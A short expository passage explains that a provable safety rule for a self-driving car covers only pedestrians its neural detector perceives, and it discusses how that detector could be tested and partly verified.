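    drive-on ← road-clear ∧ ¬pedestrian-ahead

If this is the only clause that lets the car drive on, one can prove that the car never drives on when `pedestrian-ahead` is true. But a network computes that predicate from camera images. If the network misses one pedestrian in a hundred, the predicate is false in that case, and the car may drive on without breaking its rule. In Bembenek and Murray's terms, the proof covers only perceived pedestrians.

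Keeping the detector separate at least makes it easier to test, since people can label images that contain pedestrians and count how many it misses. Repairing it still involves the problems of editing a network. A verifier could prove that the detector is correct on images close to particular labelled ones, but proving that it never misses a pedestrian would first require a mathematical definition of which images contain one.
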